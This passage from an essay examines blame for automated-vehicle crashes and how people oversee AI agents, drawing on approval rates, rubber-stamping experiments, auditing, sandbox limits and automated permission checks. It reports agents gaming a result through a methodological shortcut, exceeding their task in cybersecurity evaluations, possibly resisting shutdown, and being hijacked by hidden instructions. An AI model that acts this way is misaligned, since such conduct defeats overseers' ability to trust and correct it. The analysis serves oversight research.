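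Many participants reasoned that by choosing to use the car, Robyn had accepted the job of supervising it. This resembles Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's argument about commanders and managers, but it is weaker when applied to a driver, who may have no idea how quickly their attention will fade, whereas a manager can look at the test results. The manufacturer had also chosen, earlier, to rely on a driver who was likely to stop paying attention.

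Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which people blamed the car or its manufacturer if the driver could not override the automation. People may therefore blame a driver just for having a steering wheel, even if there is no time to use it. Opinions might change with experience, since 201 of the 250 people Beckers and colleagues recruited rarely or never drove such cars. David Abbink, one of the researchers, suggested in TU Delft's interview that the public needs better information about how automation affects drivers.

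### After the Uber crash

The family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car in Tempe, settled with the company within two weeks. Woodall (2018) reported in *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim* that the agreement was with her husband and daughter and that its terms were not public.

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment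 in pedestrian death* (2023) reports.

At the hearing, the prosecutor argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The defence also disputed that she had been watching television, saying the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If so, she was still looking away from the road, but at something her employer had given her to use. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial resolved this dispute.

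Chiodo and colleagues write that "both criminal and civil liability" fell on the operator, Vasquez. They are right about criminal liability. *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024), which they cite, also concludes that she alone bore it. But their claim about civil liability is misleading. Uber settled the family's claim, and none of these accounts mentions a civil judgment against Vasquez, although a settlement is not a court's finding that Uber was liable. Chiodo and colleagues also go too far in writing that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any form, since Arizona's governor barred it from continuing its tests there.

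Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react. It was reasonable to blame her, but not to prosecute only her. Uber's managers had chosen to remove the second operator and switch off the car's original emergency brakes, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, in which nobody has enough control. Stamp notes that Arizona's legislators and courts have consistently supported criminal sanctions for culpable corporations, so the state had the legal means to pursue the company.

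Civil courts can divide fault more easily. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the jury in a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver, who admitted taking his eyes off the road, and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's part of the damages was about $243 million.

### Does a better explanation blur responsibility?

In these crashes, investigators could establish fairly well what the driver and the company had each done. Chiodo and colleagues expect this to be much harder for the design they prefer, involved interaction, in which a person answers many questions from a program and the answers affect the result.

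Chiodo and colleagues think a result is easier to explain when the program puts questions to a person while working on it. But each answer changes what the program does next, and each question changes how the person sees the case, so the longer the exchange, the harder it is to tell which human or machine step was decisive. When someone only approves or rejects a finished result, anybody can identify the one decision that person made. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it.

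However, the person who made the final decision may not deserve the blame. A bank employee who approves a score she can't check is easy to identify, but blaming her for a mistake in it would make her a moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues themselves object to this scapegoating. If a bank moves to a longer dialogue, it may therefore lose only a clear way of assigning blame that was often unfair.

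"Unavoidable" also seems too strong. Suppose the bank replaces its opaque program with a scorecard of 20 published rules, and an employee makes one decision at the end. Both the result and the employee's part in it are easy to explain. The scorecard may be less accurate, but the bank does not have to choose between explanation and clear responsibility. The trade-off arises when the program is opaque and its questions are the main source of information about what it is doing.

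Good records can reduce the trade-off further. If an employee gave one wrong answer, an investigator can rerun the program with the right answer and see whether the result changes. This is harder if the right answer leads to a question that didn't come up the first time, because the records contain no answer to it from the employee.

As Chiodo and colleagues argue, even a complete log can't always settle who caused a harm. Suppose a program asks three employees about a loan applicant and refuses the loan if at least two of them answer unfavourably. All three answer unfavourably, and all three are wrong. Correcting any one answer would leave two unfavourable ones, and the loan would still be refused. None of the employees therefore caused the refusal under the usual legal test, by which a person causes a harm only if it wouldn't have happened without their mistake. But the log still records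 all three mistakes, and a court could hold the employees or their employer responsible if it used a different test of causation.

### Lessons from asbestos

British courts have used such a test for workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. As Chiodo and colleagues explain, a single fibre can trigger the disease, and doctors can't determine which employer's asbestos caused it. Under the usual test, a worker might have lost against all of them. The courts instead held employers liable if they had "materially increased the risk of harm".

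The next problem was how to divide the damages. Suppose a worker is owed £200,000 and spent 50 per cent of the total exposure time with one employer, 30 per cent with another and 20 per cent with a third. Under the approach the House of Lords confirmed in 2006, the employers would owe £100,000, £60,000 and £40,000 respectively. If the first had gone bankrupt, the worker might get only £100,000. The Compensation Act 2006 let the worker recover the full £200,000 from any one employer, who could then seek contributions from the others. This shifted the risk that an employer couldn't pay from the worker to the remaining employers.

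Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat failures of involved interaction similarly. If nobody can tell whether biased training data, poor training of staff or an exhausted employee led to a harmful decision, everyone who materially increased the risk could be liable. Companies would then have a reason to reduce those risks, and the employee would be less likely to take all the blame.

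The comparison with asbestos is limited because asbestos exposures can be compared by duration, but there is no obvious way to compare a biased dataset with a double shift. Some legal scholars also criticise the asbestos rulings for resting more on public policy than on legal principle. If victims could claim the full amount from any contributor, they might be able to claim it from the tired employee. They would usually prefer to sue a company with money, but a court that wanted to avoid scapegoating the employee would also have to limit what the company could recover from its staff.

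Shared liability mainly determines who pays. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that this doesn't settle who deserves blame, who owes the public an explanation or how to prevent the next accident. No-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without identifying a culprit, also leave these questions open. Such a scheme would suit the cyclist's family in the earlier example, where nobody did anything wrong. But a company that can easily afford the payments may have little reason to make its system safer.

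A designer's duties can apply before anyone is harmed. Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers should build in safeguards even against an operator's malice or serious negligence. An inspector could check whether a car alerts its driver in time, or whether a bank's program asks its staff the relevant questions, without working out who caused a particular harm. If the safeguards are missing, the company has failed in its duty, however long and complicated the exchange between the person and the machine.

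## Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal from a person, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, such as by running code, editing files or sending messages. A loan program produces one score, which a bank employee can accept or reject. By contrast, an agent asked to move a hospital's appointments to new software may take hundreds of actions over several hours, and many of those actions depend on earlier ones.

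It is hard to say what the overseer of such an agent should approve. Approving the goal leaves the agent free to choose the method. Approving the plan helps only until the agent changes it, which agents often do when they run into errors. Even approving each action, which seems safest, can miss harm that arises only when actions are combined. For example, the agent might ask to copy some patient records into a test folder, then two hours later ask to give an outside contractor access to that folder. An overseer who had forgotten the first request would have no reason to refuse the second.

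### Three hundred requests a day

Imagine that Lena, a developer at the hospital, has to approve every action and gets 300 requests in a day. The time this takes depends on how carefully she reads:

| Time per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 2½ hours |
| 1 minute | 5 hours |
| 2 minutes | 10 hours |

People who use Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its developer, Anthropic. If Lena spread those hours over five days, she would have four hours a day, and spending 48 seconds on each request would use all of that time.

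Most requests don't need 48 seconds. Perhaps 240 of them are routine, such as reading a file, and take five seconds each. Another 55 change something and need a minute each, and five could do lasting damage and need ten minutes each. Reviewing them all this way would take just over two hours, but Lena doesn't know in advance which five are dangerous. If she gives every request ten seconds, she finishes in 50 minutes but spends only ten seconds on a command that could delete the hospital's appointments.

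### How often people say no

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If only six of Lena's 300 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't agree to everything. Those rejections don't prove vigilance either, since someone may reject a plan just because they want a different design. To detect rubber-stamping, one has to know whether people approve requests they should refuse.

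Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Lena would reach her fiftieth request with five-sixths of the day's requests still to come.

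The testers had less to lose than Lena because they weren't working on their own projects. People who click quickly also get through more requests, so the decline may partly reflect a larger share of fast clickers after 50 requests, as well as fading attention. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97 per cent figure.

Many users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

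Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site about AI, interprets the same figures more sceptically, noting that these users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 per cent of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption. Not every interruption means the user caught an error. People were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

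In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch, so the agent keeps working when they are away. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with the testers supports that view, but the usage data show only what people do, not whether watching the agent prevents more harm than approving each action. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if people let it run longer.

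### Auditing, monitoring and steering

In 2025, OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, argues that a person can have a pause button and an approval prompt and still be unable to supervise an agent. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Science is a good setting for studying oversight because a correct number is of little use to a scientist if the method behind it is wrong.

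They break effective oversight down into four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its final output.
- **Control** over its behaviour, for example by limiting which tools and data it can use.
- **Intervention** in time to pause, redirect or undo its work.

The first three make the fourth useful. Yet the builders of the systems Passi and Singh observed mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The list overlaps with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but it leaves out the overseer's self-control and intentions. Lena could have all four components and still oversee the agent poorly because she is exhausted or wants the project finished by Friday.

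People can audit an agent's work after it finishes. One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's procedure, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

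Audits like this take time, and they happen after any damage is done. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

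Monitoring an agent while it works leaves time to prevent damage, but the overseer has to understand a lot of information before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few informative cues. In one task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier.

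The plot would not reveal every error. One of the laboratory's programming languages counts from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The lines would still alternate, but the labels would describe the wrong moments. This example also provides little evidence about whether people can monitor agents live, because the team didn't watch them continuously and mostly examined their work afterwards.

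Steering means setting boundaries and giving instructions before the work starts. The laboratory team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. With sparse instructions, the agent had to make more assumptions, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and they could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent merely assembled what the scientists had already worked out. Ordinary users have a similar problem, because spelling out every step takes much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

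### When the agent is more able than its overseer

Lena may also be a worse programmer than the agent. If so, she can't reliably check its code by comparing it with what she would have written, and when she disagrees with it, she will often be wrong. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person made results worse on average.

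But checking an agent's work can be much easier than doing it. Lena doesn't need to understand the agent's code to confirm that all 40,000 appointments appear exactly once in the new system. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to oversee for this reason, while checking a result in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. The fruit fly example shows that such tests can miss a wrong method that gives the right answer by luck, and it took a biologist to see why that mattered.

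An overseer with less technical skill may still have information that the agent lacks. Lena might know that nurses record allergies in a field labelled "other", which an agent could reasonably discard. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught a faulty program's errors partly because they had their own information. The tracking condition requires someone to supply the human reasons, and that person need not be the best programmer.

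An agent can support human oversight by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent won't ask about an assumption it is already sure of, such as that an "other" field contains nothing useful.

Overseers cannot count on better models being easier to supervise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people catch frontier models misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

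### Fewer and weightier checkpoints

The hospital could have the agent request approval only for its plan and for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, Lena would get two or three requests a day instead of 300 and could spend ten minutes on each. If one request a week is dangerous, and it is for an irreversible action, about one in 12 of her requests would be dangerous instead of one in 1,500. People are less likely to miss something that appears that often.

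This brings Lena's authority closer to what she can actually exercise, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require. She remains a trivial monitor in Chiodo and colleagues' scheme if she can only approve or stop an action, but she shapes the result if the agent lets her choose between, for example, two ways of merging duplicate records. Such choices are fairly common. When Claude Code stopped by itself, 35 per cent of the time it was to let the user choose between approaches.

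The weak point is deciding which actions are irreversible, which Claude did in Anthropic's study. Giving a contractor access to a folder of patient records looks reversible because Lena can withdraw the access an hour later, but that won't undo any downloads the contractor has already made.

### Limits set in advance

The hospital could also have the agent work on a copy of the appointments, without internet access. These limits hold even while Lena is asleep. Like restrictions on where and how long a weapon may operate, they can give people control without anyone approving each step, as long as somebody meets the tracing condition.

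AISI relied too little on limits in some of its own tests. It gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter control of internet access and monitoring of evaluations as they run. Restricting agents' access also means the institute learns less about what an attacker could do.

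Users often loosen limits that get in their way. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An employer therefore has to put the most important limits where staff can't remove them. But limits don't prevent mistakes made within them, and the agent that used one fly to represent the group had broken no rule about access.

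### Letting a machine check

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. On the same dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89.0 per cent and missed 116. The testers had caught six of those 116, so having them review the commands the check let through would have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent.

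The automated check was far better at stopping dangerous commands than the people it replaced. But it can also do harm by blocking good commands, which the comparison doesn't cover. At Gusto, one of the companies using the check, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the check is useful, though the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

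Anthropic also reports that, with the check on, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models through instructions hidden in web pages and other material succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison, who worries more about such attacks than about accidents, would "love to believe" that the company has solved the problem. The test is weak evidence for the check, because only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the same models without it. The test also used only 72 different attacks, each tried ten times.

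A better fail-safe doesn't determine who is responsible for the commands it misses. Lena no longer sees most actions, so blaming her for one she didn't see would make her a moral crumple zone. The hospital's managers chose the arrangement, but they can fairly be held responsible for it only if they are in a position to understand how the agent and the check can each fail. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, though the user may have been working on something else for hours by then.

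### A guaranteed power to stop

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. According to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), its overriding aim is that humans keep "meaningful control" over AI. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would, among other things, require models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task.

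The last rule addresses a weakness of agents, which can go to dangerous lengths to finish a job. But Microsoft published the rules as a draft, which it planned to revise after a six-week public consultation and use to guide the development of models from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown may make resistance unlikely, but it can't rule it out. To be sure of stopping the agent, the hospital needs a method that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cutting off its access to the hospital's computers.

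Microsoft's phrase also requires more than the power to stop an agent. As in the off-switch game, that power is of little use to someone who can't tell a good action from a bad one. The draft's rule on understandable communication would help, but Lena would still need time to read what the agent wrote. She would also need permission to halt a project that her manager wants finished, which a code for models can't give her.

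Stopping an agent can also do damage. If Lena halts it halfway through the move, some appointments may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. The hospital would need a stop button, a tested way to restore the old system, and someone on duty who is allowed to use both.
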